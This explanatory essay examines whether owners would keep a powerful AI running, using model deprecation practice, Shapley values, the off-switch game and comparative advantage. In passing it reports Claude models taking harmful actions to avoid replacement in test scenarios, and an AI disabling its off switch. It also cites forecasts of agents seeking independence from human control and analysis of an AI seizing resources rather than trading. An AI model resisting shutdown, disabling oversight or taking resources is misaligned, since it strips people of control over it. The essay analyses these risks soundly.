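# Would a powerful AI be kept running for the value it adds to others?

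## What it means to keep an AI system, and who decides

Companies that build large AI models also withdraw them. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. After that date, requests to the model from the developers' software will fail. The model still works, but according to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's running list of such notices, the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. It advises users of Opus 4.5 to move to a successor, Claude Opus 5.5.

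Owners of much more capable systems will face the same decision. A powerful AI would work among owners, customers, governments and other AI systems. Such a group is a coalition if its members produce more together than they would apart. Even if the AI adds a great deal to what the coalition produces, that may not be enough to keep it running. People seldom throw away what is useful to them, but the owner of Opus 4.5 has set a date for switching it off even though it is useful.

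### Four meanings of "keeping"

A trained model is a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model again. Storing the weights is the cheapest way to keep a system, because a file on a disk uses no AI chips and needs hardly any attention. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a "small and low-cost" first step. Retiring a model means ending access to it, whether or not anyone keeps the weights. Deletion seems to be rare in general. Caswell reported in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (2026) that retired models are almost never erased. A stored model does no work for anyone and provides only the option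 of running it later.

A company can also run a model only for its own staff. Anthropic's staff use a system the company calls Model 2 "heavily" for coding, generating data and multi-step tasks. The company has no plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Internal use takes hardware and power, but only enough for one company's workforce, and the owner doesn't have to support or police millions of outside users.

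Offering a model to customers costs far more. Each model needs its own machines with its weights loaded, ready for requests at any hour, and engineers to maintain it. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of public access therefore rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It is less clear how much a company could save by running an old model only occasionally, which commenters on the forum LessWrong debated under the post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*. One expected occasional restarts to cost nearly as much as continuous service. Another replied that most of the expense is computing answers for millions of users, so a monthly run would cost almost nothing unless the old software was hard to reinstall. Both are outsiders' guesses, but the second fits Anthropic's practice better. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that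 Anthropic kept that model available to paying subscribers after formally retiring it, but could not afford to do this for every model.

Finally, "keeping" can mean letting one particular agent carry on. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model joined to an ordinary program that keeps the model running over time and holds it to its tasks. An agent may also have a memory of past work, unfinished jobs and a reputation among its users. Thousands of agents can run on the same weights, so an owner can end any one of them without touching the model. The owner can also move an agent's memory and tasks onto a newer model and retire the old one. Storing the memory costs little. The main expenses are computing, which adds up for an agent that works around the clock, and paying people to supervise it.

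Some AI agents might one day pay their own running costs. In an essay about AI systems escaping containment, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, predicted that future agents will seek independence from human control and "will pay their own bills for the compute they run on", perhaps by selling services to people (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Such an agent would no longer depend on its owner's budget, but someone would still have to sell it computing time.

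A prediction that people will keep a valuable AI can be true only of its weights. On the morning of January 23, for example, Anthropic will still hold Opus 4.5's weights, but developers who try to use the model will get an error message.

### Who can end a system's operation

The owner has the most direct power. By retiring a model, it gives up the revenue and goodwill of users who preferred that model, but it gets back hardware and engineers' time. It may also remove a danger. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that companies will have an overriding incentive to turn off or reprogram even a partly misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. In their example, a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by forty percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with an overlap of eighty percent. The percentages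 are invented, but the comparison is realistic, because an owner with a better system available will compare the old one with that system and may retire it even if it still has value.

An owner can also lose this power by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as some developers do. Everyone with a copy can then decide whether to run it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that the developer can no longer revoke access (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

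Customers decide by continuing to pay or leaving. A customer who leaves may get a cheaper or more reliable service, but bears the one-off switching cost of rewriting software, testing the replacement and retraining staff. Large customers can switch quickly. Roytburg reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026) that in June 2026 the US Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since their dispute over military uses of Claude. The figure is the department's own, published during a public feud, but it suggests that heavy use protects a supplier less than one might expect when other models can do similar work.

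Most developers rent at least part of their computing, which gives the cloud provider a say in whether a model keeps running. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, cites a SpaceX prospectus describing a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel. If SpaceX did, it would lose $15 billion a year and regain two computing clusters to use or rent out. A provider's interests can also conflict. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and sells it computing, but its Bedrock service also sells models that compete with Claude. Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, so it may stop offering a model before or after Anthropic does.

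Governments can overrule all of these parties. On June 12, 2026, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on July 1. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company protested that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a minor flaw that other public models shared. Such an order protects a government against a threat it fears, in this case the use of the models to find weaknesses in software. But the government also loses something, because defenders use the same models to find and repair those weaknesses, as the security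 executive Chris Wysopal told Roytburg. Anthropic and its customers suffered most of the immediate harm. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

AI systems may also come to help decide which AI systems are kept. Tomašev and his co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe a chain in which one agent answers a user's request by calling on a second, which calls on a third. Credit for the result passes back down the chain according to how useful each contribution was. An agent that hands out work can drop a supplier for a better or cheaper one. This does not switch the supplier off, but an agent without work earns nothing, so its owner has little reason to keep paying for it. Changing suppliers also means giving up one with a known record and finding out whether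 the new one is reliable. Tomašev and his co-authors are proposing such a market, not reporting on an existing one.

### The system as property

None of these parties needs the AI system's consent. Salib and Goldstein note that under current law an AI system is the property of the company that created it, and the company's leaders make essentially all the decisions about what happens to it. *AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission of England and Wales, also starts from the position that AI has no legal personality. Unlike a corporation, an AI system cannot own property, make contracts or go to court, so the law deals with the people and companies who build and use it.

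Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognize legal personhood in artificial intelligence, and applies the same rule to plants, land and the weather, among other things. In an opinion piece for The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or passed laws denying AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted theirs. Rost objects that none of these laws provides for review as the science develops. A court challenge to Utah's law was pending in June 2026.

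A customer can sign a contract that obliges a provider to keep serving a model, but the model cannot sign one itself. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, but no model could sue if the company broke that promise. Any security an AI system has therefore depends on what other parties want and what they owe one another. Salib and Goldstein propose to change this by letting AI systems make contracts and hold property.

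### What an argument from value has to show

The economic case for keeping a useful system begins with gains from trade, the benefits that parties get from an exchange and would not have without it. Salib and Goldstein explain that in an ordinary bargain, each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, so both end up better off. They apply this idea to humans and AI systems trading with each other, and argue that both would gain more from peace than from conflict. The idea does not carry over directly to a model like Opus 4.5, because the owner and the customer trade the model's services and receive the gains. The model keeps running only if the bargain between them holds.

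An example with invented numbers shows how such a bargain can fail. A model does work worth $50,000 a month to a firm, and its upkeep (hardware, power, maintenance and supervision) costs the provider $20,000 a month. Both sides benefit at any price between those figures, and they have $30,000 of gains to divide. How they divide it depends on each side's disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. If the firm has no other way to get the work done, it gets nothing, so it might agree to pay almost $50,000. Suppose a rival model does the same work for $24,000. The firm can buy from the rival and still be $26,000 ahead, so it will not pay the first provider more than $24,000.

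The provider has alternatives too. Suppose it could use the same chips to serve a newer model and earn $6,000 a month after expenses. That $6,000 is the opportunity cost of keeping the old model, meaning the value of the best other use of the same resources. It raises the provider's lowest acceptable price from $20,000 to $26,000, which is more than the firm will pay. The provider therefore retires the model, even though it was doing $50,000 worth of work on $20,000 of upkeep. Together, the firm and provider are $2,000 a month better off. A switching cost could change the result. If moving to the rival would cost the firm $36,000, or $3,000 a month over a year, the rival would effectively cost $27,000 a month. The provider would then keep the old model running for that year, at a price between $26,000 and $27,000 a month.

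To conclude that a coalition has good reason to keep a powerful AI for its value, one therefore has to establish three claims:

- The system adds value to the coalition.
- That value exceeds the system's full cost, which includes upkeep, opportunity cost and risk.
- Nothing cheaper supplies the same value.

The model in the example satisfies the claims about value and cost, but a cheaper substitute still replaces it. Anthropic retires models for similar reasons. It wants to use the capacity for something else and can recommend a replacement, without calling Opus 4.5 worthless.

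Risk is harder to weigh than the other downsides of keeping an AI system. In the report that described Model 2, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and it continued to use the model heavily. In the June order, a government gave much more weight to a different risk. People can also disagree about whether a replacement provides "the same value". Anthropic concedes that some users find a particular old model more useful or compelling than its more capable successors, so for them the recommended model only partly replaces it.

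Whether anyone should keep an AI system for its own sake is a separate, moral question. The answer depends on whether the system has experiences or interests that matter morally, and its usefulness has no bearing on that. Anthropic's list of the drawbacks of retiring models similarly separates the drawbacks for users from risks to the models' welfare, which it calls the most speculative item. The list also includes safety, which is a practical concern like the effects on users. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. A company might therefore preserve old models to make such behavior less likely, even if it doesn't believe they have interests. Anthropic also interviews its models before retiring them and records their stated preferences, but its 2025 commitments did not include a promise to act on them.

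## How much a system adds to a coalition after its costs

The example of the $50,000 model had one customer, one provider and one rival. Real coalitions have more members, and what an AI system adds to one depends on who else is in it. Economists and mathematicians study this problem in cooperative game theory. They start from what every possible group of members could produce and work out how the members might divide what they produce together.

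### What each group can produce

*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) explains the basic model for newcomers. The model assigns each group S that the members could form a number v(S), the total payoff the group can secure by itself. One number per group is enough if members can pay one another in money and outsiders can't stop the group from reaching its total.

Suppose an institution H, perhaps a group of hospitals, can work with a powerful AI system A, a cheaper system B, both, or neither. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars over one year.

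| Group | Product, v(S) | Running costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H alone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| H and A | 100 | 16 | 84 |
| H and B | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| H, A and B | 100 | 21 | 79 |

Any group without H produces 0, because only H can turn the systems' work into money. The running costs include upkeep and opportunity cost.

A raises H's product to 100, while B raises it only to 90. But A costs 11 more to run, so H and B together produce 1 more than H and A after costs. Running both systems is worse than running either one, because B costs 5 and adds nothing to what H and A already produce.

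The company that supplies A receives any money the model assigns to A, so "A's share" below means that company's income from A.

A member's marginal contribution is what the coalition would lose if that member left. A's contribution is 80 in a coalition with H alone, 10 with H and B, and 0 with B alone, so it depends on who else is in the coalition. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove that for teams of language models, one fixed number per agent can account for every group's results only if the agents never interact.

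They also give an example in which two agents answer the same question, and a program called a router sends out the first agent's answer 80 percent of the time. When both answers are right, the team succeeds every time, and it would do so without the first agent. A rule that rewards whichever agent the router picks would still give the first agent an average reward of 0.8, although its marginal contribution is zero. So heavy use of a system doesn't establish that people would lose much without it.

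Size and power are also poor guides to how much a member adds to a coalition. Serrano describes a parliament with 100 seats, where a law needs 51 votes. Two parties have 46 seats each, another has 5, and three tiny parties have one each. Any two of the three largest parties can pass a law together, so the party with 5 seats has as much influence as a party with 46. Likewise, a weak AI system with a skill the coalition lacks could add far more than a very capable system whose work others already do.

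### A fair share of the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to combine all of a member's marginal contributions into one figure in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it with a simple picture. The members arrive one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for whatever the group's product rises by on arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average of these credits over all possible orders. Three members can arrive in six orders:

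| Order of arrival | What A adds |
|---|---|
| H, A, B | 80 |
| H, B, A | 10 |
| B, H, A | 10 |
| A, H, B | 0 |
| A, B, H | 0 |
| B, A, H | 0 |

A's credits add up to 100, and its share is a sixth of that, or 16.7. The same calculation gives 71.7 for H and 11.7 for B, and the three shares account for the whole product of 100.

With more members it is quicker to count groups than orders. For n members, the formula for member i is:

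Shapley value of i = sum, over every group S that contains i, of [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here |S| is the number of members in S, and an exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which i arrives just after the other members of S and before everyone else. For A, the group of H and A has a weight of one sixth, and the full group has a weight of one third. The other groups add nothing to the sum, so it is 80/6 + 10/3, which is 16.7 again.

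Shapley began with properties that a fair division should have, rather than with random arrivals, and proved that only one rule has them all. The shares must add up to the full product. Members who contribute the same to every group must get the same share, and a member who never contributes anything must get nothing. Finally, if the same members play two games, their shares in the combined game must equal the sum of their shares in each. Serrano thinks this last property has the least moral content, since it mainly keeps the arithmetic simple.

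H would do better to choose B, which nets it 85, than A, which nets it 84, even though A's fair share of 16.7 seems to justify the 16 it costs to run. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, proposes to calculate Shapley values from each group's product minus its members' running costs, so that an expensive agent gets less credit. A's value is then 0.7, so A still seems worth running on this measure.

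The table of orders explains the mismatch. Of A's 100 points of credit, 80 come from the one order in which A joins H before B does, because H would otherwise be working alone. But when H actually chooses a supplier, B is already available, so H would not have to work alone without A.

One could object that these calculations assume the full coalition runs both systems, which no sensible institution would do. Suppose instead that any group can leave a system off and avoid its cost. The full coalition then runs only B and nets 85. A's Shapley value rises from 0.7 to 10.7, even though A does no work in that coalition. The credit again comes from the order H, A, B, where adding A raises H's net result from 20 to 84.

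A small change in the competitor can also reverse the decision while barely changing A's credit. If B brought H's product to 88 instead of 90, H and B would net 83, and H would choose A. A's Shapley value before costs would rise only from 16.7 to 17.3.

### What a competitor leaves for A to earn

Serrano treats the Shapley value as a good answer to what members *should* receive. He uses the core to predict what they *will* receive when they can freely form and leave groups. A division of the joint product is in the core if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving.

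In the example, H and B can produce 90 without A. If A received more than 10 of the 100, H and B would have less than 90 and would gain by leaving together, so no core division gives A more than 10. Since A costs 16 to run, its supplier would lose at least 6.

The Shapley division fails this test because it gives H and A a combined 88.3, while they could produce 100 without B. Eslami recalls a classical result that the Shapley value lies in the core when every member adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. That condition isn't met here, because A adds 80 to H alone but only 10 to H and B together.

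A's ceiling of 10 is an example of a general idea in business strategy. *Value-based Business Strategy* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 1996) defines a firm's "added value" and shows that, under certain conditions, a firm can't capture more than its added value. The paper says that positive added value comes from differences between the firm and other firms. A can earn up to 10 because it does something for H that B doesn't. If B were just as good, A's ceiling would be 0.

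These core figures leave out running costs, and they make B look even worse off than A because H and A can produce the full 100 without B, so B's share must be 0. When costs are included and a system can be left off, the best total is 85, from H and B. A's profit must then be 0, and B's can be anything from 0 to 1, because H could get 84 by using A instead. B's supplier can therefore charge H between 5 and 6, with competition from A keeping the price that low even though A never runs.

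An example from Shapley suggests that the core may give too little to members who face competition. Some people each own a right glove and others a left glove, and gloves have value only in pairs, at one dollar a pair. With two right gloves and one left, the owners of the right gloves compete until the price of a right glove falls to zero, and the core also gives them nothing. Their Shapley values are about 17 cents each. Shapley argued that this small amount reflects real bargaining power, because the owners of a good in oversupply could agree to hold some of it back to raise its price.

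The suppliers of A and B could try the same thing. If they bargained as a bloc, H's only alternative would be to work alone for 20, so they could demand a profit of up to 65. But they would make the most money by running B and leaving A off, since that plan nets 85. A's supplier might receive a good part of the money in return for not offering A to H, but A itself would still not run.

Some bargaining procedures also end in the Shapley division. Serrano describes one by Hart and Mas-Colell, in which a randomly chosen member proposes a division. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to leave with nothing. H has little reason to bargain under such rules when it could sign a contract with B.

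Without B in the example, H produces 20 alone and 100 with A, so A's marginal contribution is 80 and its supplier can charge anything from 16 to 80. H and A together net 84, which is 64 more than H alone, so H keeps A. A's work and running cost are the same as before, and H's decision has changed only because B is no longer available to replace A.

Without B, the Shapley value can instead understate what A adds. It divides A's contribution of 80 equally between H and A, which gives A 40. If A cost 50 to run, its fair share would not cover that cost, but H and A together would still net 50, compared with 20 for H alone. Shapley found a similar gap when he modeled a landlord who hires peasants. The peasants' fair share of the crop can be above or below a wage equal to what the last worker adds, depending on how the harvest grows with the number of workers.

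The reason to keep A depends on how much worse H would do with its best available alternative. A fair share of credit is the wrong quantity for this decision because it averages over situations that the institution isn't in, including some in which the replacement doesn't exist.

### Comparing whole groups

In the example, retention depends on the difference between the best net result the coalition can reach with the system and the best it can reach without it. For A, that difference is 84 − 85 = −1 if B is available and 84 − 20 = 64 if B is not.

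A's marginal contribution is different when B is already running. Adding A to H and B raises the product by 10 and costs 16, so an institution that runs B would lose 6 by running A alongside it. An institution that already runs A would gain only 1 by switching to B, so a switching cost of more than 1 would keep A in service.

The order in which people make decisions can therefore affect which system survives. Eslami proposes building teams of AI agents by activating an agent only if the value it is expected to add exceeds the cost of using it. The main version of the procedure repeatedly picks the agent that adds most to the group's product, checks that the gain exceeds the agent's cost, and never removes an agent. In the example, it starts with H and then adds A, because A contributes 80 and B only 70. B would then add nothing, so the procedure stops. H is left with A and a net result of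 84, although 85 was available. An institution that considers only whether a newcomer would improve its present arrangements could make the same mistake and keep A by default. Eslami also discusses a procedure that considers removing agents as well as adding them.

Running every available system at once can lower the net result. In a computer simulation with eight agents and 500 invented tasks, Eslami's main procedure reached 99.5 percent of the best possible net result while using about two agents per task. Activating all eight reached only 38.8 percent. These figures depend on knowing what each group would produce. When Eslami made the estimates noisy, or made some skills valuable only in combination, the procedure fell to as little as 66 percent of the best result.

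The example has that kind of combination, because A adds nothing alone and 80 beside H. Eslami proves that an agent's marginal contribution stays close to its Shapley value if its skills overlap little with those of the others and no agent adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. A fails the second condition, so the proof doesn't cover cases like this. In real teams, people have to estimate these values from experiments and could easily miss a difference as small as the 1 between A and B.

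### Uncertain harm and the power to stop

So far A's results have been certain. If A might instead do serious harm, then H and A, without B, have a 0.95 probability of netting 84 as before and a 0.05 probability of losing 2,000. Their expected result is 0.95 × 84 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −20.2, which is worse than the 20 H gets alone.

A would help H in nineteen cases out of twenty, and nothing could replace it, but H still loses on average by running it. A would be worth running only if the chance of disaster were below about 3.1 percent. Few people who estimate such risks could confidently tell 3 percent from 5, so two careful institutions could reach opposite decisions about the same system.

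Now suppose H can buy a test for 5 that reveals the bad case before any harm occurs. If A passes, H runs it and nets 84. If A fails, H works alone and gets 20. The expected result is 0.95 × 84 + 0.05 × 20 − 5, or 75.8. A's abilities and its chance of being dangerous are the same as before, but H can now run it because H can find out about the danger and stop in time.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts this point in mathematical form. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human, and it doesn't know which. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If it waits, a human who judges correctly allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. For the human, waiting is on average never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever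 both good and bad outcomes are possible. The paper compares this result to a theorem that getting information before a decision never lowers the decision's expected value.

The gain from having the switch is the smaller of two averages: the benefit the human would miss by never allowing the action, and the loss the human would suffer by always allowing it. In the example, A has a 95% chance of adding 64 to what H could earn alone and a 5% chance of leaving H 2,020 worse off, so the averages are 60.8 and 101. The gain is 60.8, which is the most H should pay for a perfect test.

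Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether a robot would leave its own off switch working, which is a different decision from H's. Their result also applies to H's decision because the robot in the game wants only what is good for the human, so its gain from waiting equals the human's gain from having a switch. If A were misaligned, a working switch would still be worth 60.8 to H, but A might have no reason to leave it working. If A could disable the switch, H's expected result would return to −20.2, and H should not run A.

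The switch is also worth less when the person using it has poor judgment. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. H's errors matter very unequally, because each false alarm loses 64 and each missed disaster loses 2,020. A test that never raised a false alarm would have to catch about 45 percent of dangerous cases before H did better with it than alone. A test that caught every dangerous case would still leave H slightly better off if it wrongly rejected A in nine out of ten safe cases.

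Control also reduces output. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies creates less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot that is too unsure of what the human wants will defer so often that it becomes too inefficient to be useful. For an institution like H, a system that waits for approval at every step might be perfectly safe and still produce much less than 100.

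### Storing a system instead of running it

Now suppose that B is available again and that A is safe after all. H prefers B because it would net 85 with B and 84 with A, but it still has to decide what to do with A's weights. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that B's supplier will withdraw it before the year's work begins. If H has deleted A, it will have to work alone and will get only 20. If it has stored A, it can bring A back and net 84. Storing A therefore gives H a 10 percent chance of gaining 64, an expected gain of 6.4. If storage costs 1, the expected net gain is 5.4.

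This assumes that H can restart A for free. Finding hardware and getting old software to work could be expensive, but H would pay for it only if B disappeared. Storing A would remain worthwhile unless restarting it cost more than 54.

The reasoning comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefits of an activity, which is generally a reason to restrict it. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains how that paper and later research changed standard cost-benefit analysis. People who preserve an ecosystem this year can still develop it next year, when they may know more about its value, but they cannot undo its destruction. Preservation therefore has an extra value that a simple estimate of average costs and benefits leaves out.

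Deleting the only copy of a model's weights is irreversible in the same way. The comparison holds as long as H will learn something useful before it has to choose. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* points out that waiting gains nothing if the uncertainty can never be resolved. H will find out whether B stays on the market, so the condition is met here. An institution that stored a dangerous system in the hope of a better safety test would be relying on someone to invent one.

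Traeger separates the benefit of preserving something from the benefit of learning more before the final choice. Quasi-option value is economists' term for the benefit of learning once one has decided to preserve. The distinction matters for A because H has three plans to choose from. The expected results below include the 10 percent chance of losing B.

| Plan | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Delete A and rely on B | 78.5 |
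| Keep running A | 84 |
| Store A for a cost of 1 and run B while it lasts | 83.9 |

Storage is worth much more than deletion but slightly less than running A. Before storage costs, the flexible plan is worth 84.9, which is 6.4 more than deletion. Of that 6.4, 5.5 comes from still having A, and H could get that much by running A and ignoring B. The remaining 0.9, the quasi-option value, comes from waiting to see what happens to B, and it is slightly less than the storage cost of 1.

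If storage cost 0.5, the flexible plan would be worth 84.4, and H would take A out of service and keep its weights. A low storage cost is probably more realistic, since Anthropic described preserving its models' weights as a low-cost step. Cheap storage makes A's weights more likely to survive, but it removes one of the best reasons to keep A running. If deletion were the only alternative, H would keep A in service whenever the chance of losing B was above about 1.5 percent. With storage, H can accept a much larger risk of losing B because it can bring A back.

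Keeping A stored can also help H negotiate with B's supplier. While H can return to A and net 84, the supplier can't charge more than 6. If A no longer existed, H could only work alone, and the supplier could charge up to 70. The expected gain of 6.4 excludes this benefit because it measures what H and its suppliers produce together, and a higher price only moves money from H to B's supplier. For H, protection against such a price rise might be worth more than insurance against losing B.

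Storage has its own risk if someone could steal the weights and use them to do harm. Suppose H would lose 2,000 from a theft. If the chance of theft were above 0.27 percent, the expected loss would exceed the net gain of 5.4 from storing A. A theft would also be as irreversible as deletion, since H could not take back the stolen copy.

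## Why gains from trade do not guarantee upkeep

In the example of H, A and B, A lost its place because B did nearly the same work for less. The economic idea of comparative advantage suggests that there might be room for both. A producer can be worse than its rivals at everything and still have a comparative advantage in some good, meaning that it gives up less of other output than they do to produce that good. If this were enough to keep an AI system running, an outdated model would always stay in use alongside its successors.

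The classic example comes from Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In England, it takes 100 men a year to make a certain amount of cloth and 120 men a year to make a certain amount of wine. In Portugal, the same cloth takes 90 men and the same wine takes 80. Portugal is better at making both, but by a wider margin for wine. If England trades its cloth for Portugal's wine, England gets the wine for the labor of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets the cloth for the labor of 80 instead of 90.

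### Trading with someone who could take instead

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall applied this idea to AI in 2007. He argued that people and AI systems would still gain from trade even if the AI systems became much more productive than people.

The online post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates the argument with a numerical example. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

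Both gain from the trade, but the AI saves only 10 joules. If it seized the 10,000 joules that the person used, it could make 500 videos. The post assumes a partner who can make a hundred videos a day and a universe that lasts one day, and concludes that the AI would try to take the energy even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. This seems to leave out the trade that the AI would lose by failing. Seizing the energy is worth a thousand times as much as trading, so if failure ends the trade, seizing it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in a thousand, which is still very low.

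*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) answers Hall with a mathematical model that divides the world into regions and gives an agent preferences about how they end up. The agent's actions can use or produce resources. Suppose it doesn't care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live. If it can extract resources there without a permanent net loss, and they let it achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan involves extracting them. The agent trades only while trade yields more than force. Even an agent that mildly prefers to leave the region alone will extract the resources if they are worth more to it.

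Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it is reasonable to expect trade while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They also model an idealized agent that always finds the best plan, which no real system does.

A strong party can also replace its trading partner. It could remove the video-maker, give the same energy to a second AI, and get 500 videos in trade instead of one. Hall seems to have thought that trade with people might be temporary. In *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, prhodes writes that Hall expected AI systems to buy things from people while there were few such systems, and eventually to trade only among themselves.

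Hall and his critics asked whether a powerful AI would keep people. When people decide whether to keep an AI, the owner is the strong party and the old model is the partner occupying something valuable, a server. The same comparison between trading and taking applies, but taking is much easier. An AI that wanted people's energy might have to fight for it and could lose, while a server's owner only has to give customers notice, though it would lose some goodwill.

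*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, another online post, points to an assumption in Ricardo's model. Each country can refuse to trade and live on what it makes itself, so any trade must leave both at least as well off as they would be alone. Horses could not refuse to work for their owners, so nothing in the theory protected them when cars arrived. An AI model is in a similar position because it is property. It also produces nothing without a server, so it could not support itself alone and would be switched off.

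### Two models and two servers

An example with invented numbers shows when comparative advantage does help an old model. A company has two identical servers. Each model can use an hour on one server to do either of two jobs.

| Model | Summaries | Code fixes | Fixes given up per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| New | 12 | 24 | 2 |

The new model is better at both fixing code and writing summaries. But it gives up two code fixes for each summary, while the old model gives up only a fifth of a fix. The old model therefore has the comparative advantage in summaries.

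Customers want ten summaries an hour and as many code fixes as possible. If each model can run only on its own server, the old model should write the ten summaries while the new one makes 24 fixes. Without the old model, the new one would spend 50 minutes of every hour on summaries and have time for only 4 fixes. So the old model adds 20 fixes an hour to the company's output, although it could make only 2 by itself.

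If either server can run either model, the company can put the new model on both. One server makes 24 fixes an hour, and the other writes the ten summaries in 50 minutes and makes 4 fixes in the time left. The total is 28 fixes an hour, 4 more than if the company kept the old model in service. The old model still has a comparative advantage in summaries, but it is not worth running for any mix of orders, because the new model does more of either job on the same server.

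Ricardo knew that his example of gains from trade depended on capital and labor staying in their own countries. He wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if England's capital and labor moved to Portugal and made both wine and cloth there. They stayed in England because people worry about capital they cannot watch over and dislike moving to a country with strange laws. No similar reluctance keeps an old model on a company's server. Anthropic can free capacity for new models by retiring old ones because the same machines can run both.

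The argument from comparative advantage therefore holds only if the resources can't be reassigned. Sometimes a server can't be reassigned, because an older machine might have too little memory for the new model, or a contract might require the company to run the old one. The old model then keeps its value until the company replaces the machine or the contract ends.

When an old model and a new one share machines, the old one has to outperform the new one at some task, measured per machine. Suppose the old model is so small that one server can run four copies at once and write 40 summaries an hour, compared with 12 for the new model. The company would then have good reason to keep the old model for summaries. This advantage may not last, since the price of AI capability keeps falling and the next small model may be better still.

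Even a model with its own server has to earn enough to cover its upkeep. If customers pay ten cents for a summary and the old model writes ten an hour, it earns $1 an hour. If power and maintenance for its server cost $1.50 an hour, the company saves money by switching the server off. The post *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that comparative advantage implies some human labor will remain valuable, but implies nothing about wages or the number of jobs. The company can use the theory to choose a job for the old model if it runs, but not to decide whether running it is worthwhile.

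### Who benefits when computing is scarce

The best-known recent use of comparative advantage in the debate about AI is Smith's (2024) defense of human jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He argues that people could still have well-paid work, for the same reason that a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one. Typing would take up time the investor could spend making deals.

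Computing power limits AI in the way that time limits the investor. In Smith's example, one unit of computing lets an AI doctor provide a one-hour appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same unit of computing would produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment loses $1,000. The human doctor uses no computing and has nothing nearly as valuable to do with the hour. So it makes sense for the human to see the patient, even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much.

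Many readers objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for what AI does best, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising however much computing there is.

Smith grants an exception for resources that people and AI both need. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they also took up urban land and people's time, and both became more valuable in other uses once motor vehicles arrived. AI and people both need energy, and if the owners of AI systems bid up its price far enough, people might be unable to afford fuel or even food. Smith thinks governments would probably step in. He also thinks the problem may never arise, because constraints other than energy make it difficult to build more computing. When the essay was republished in 2026, he added that it could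 be read as a case for some limit on data centers, so that they never take too much of the land and energy people need.

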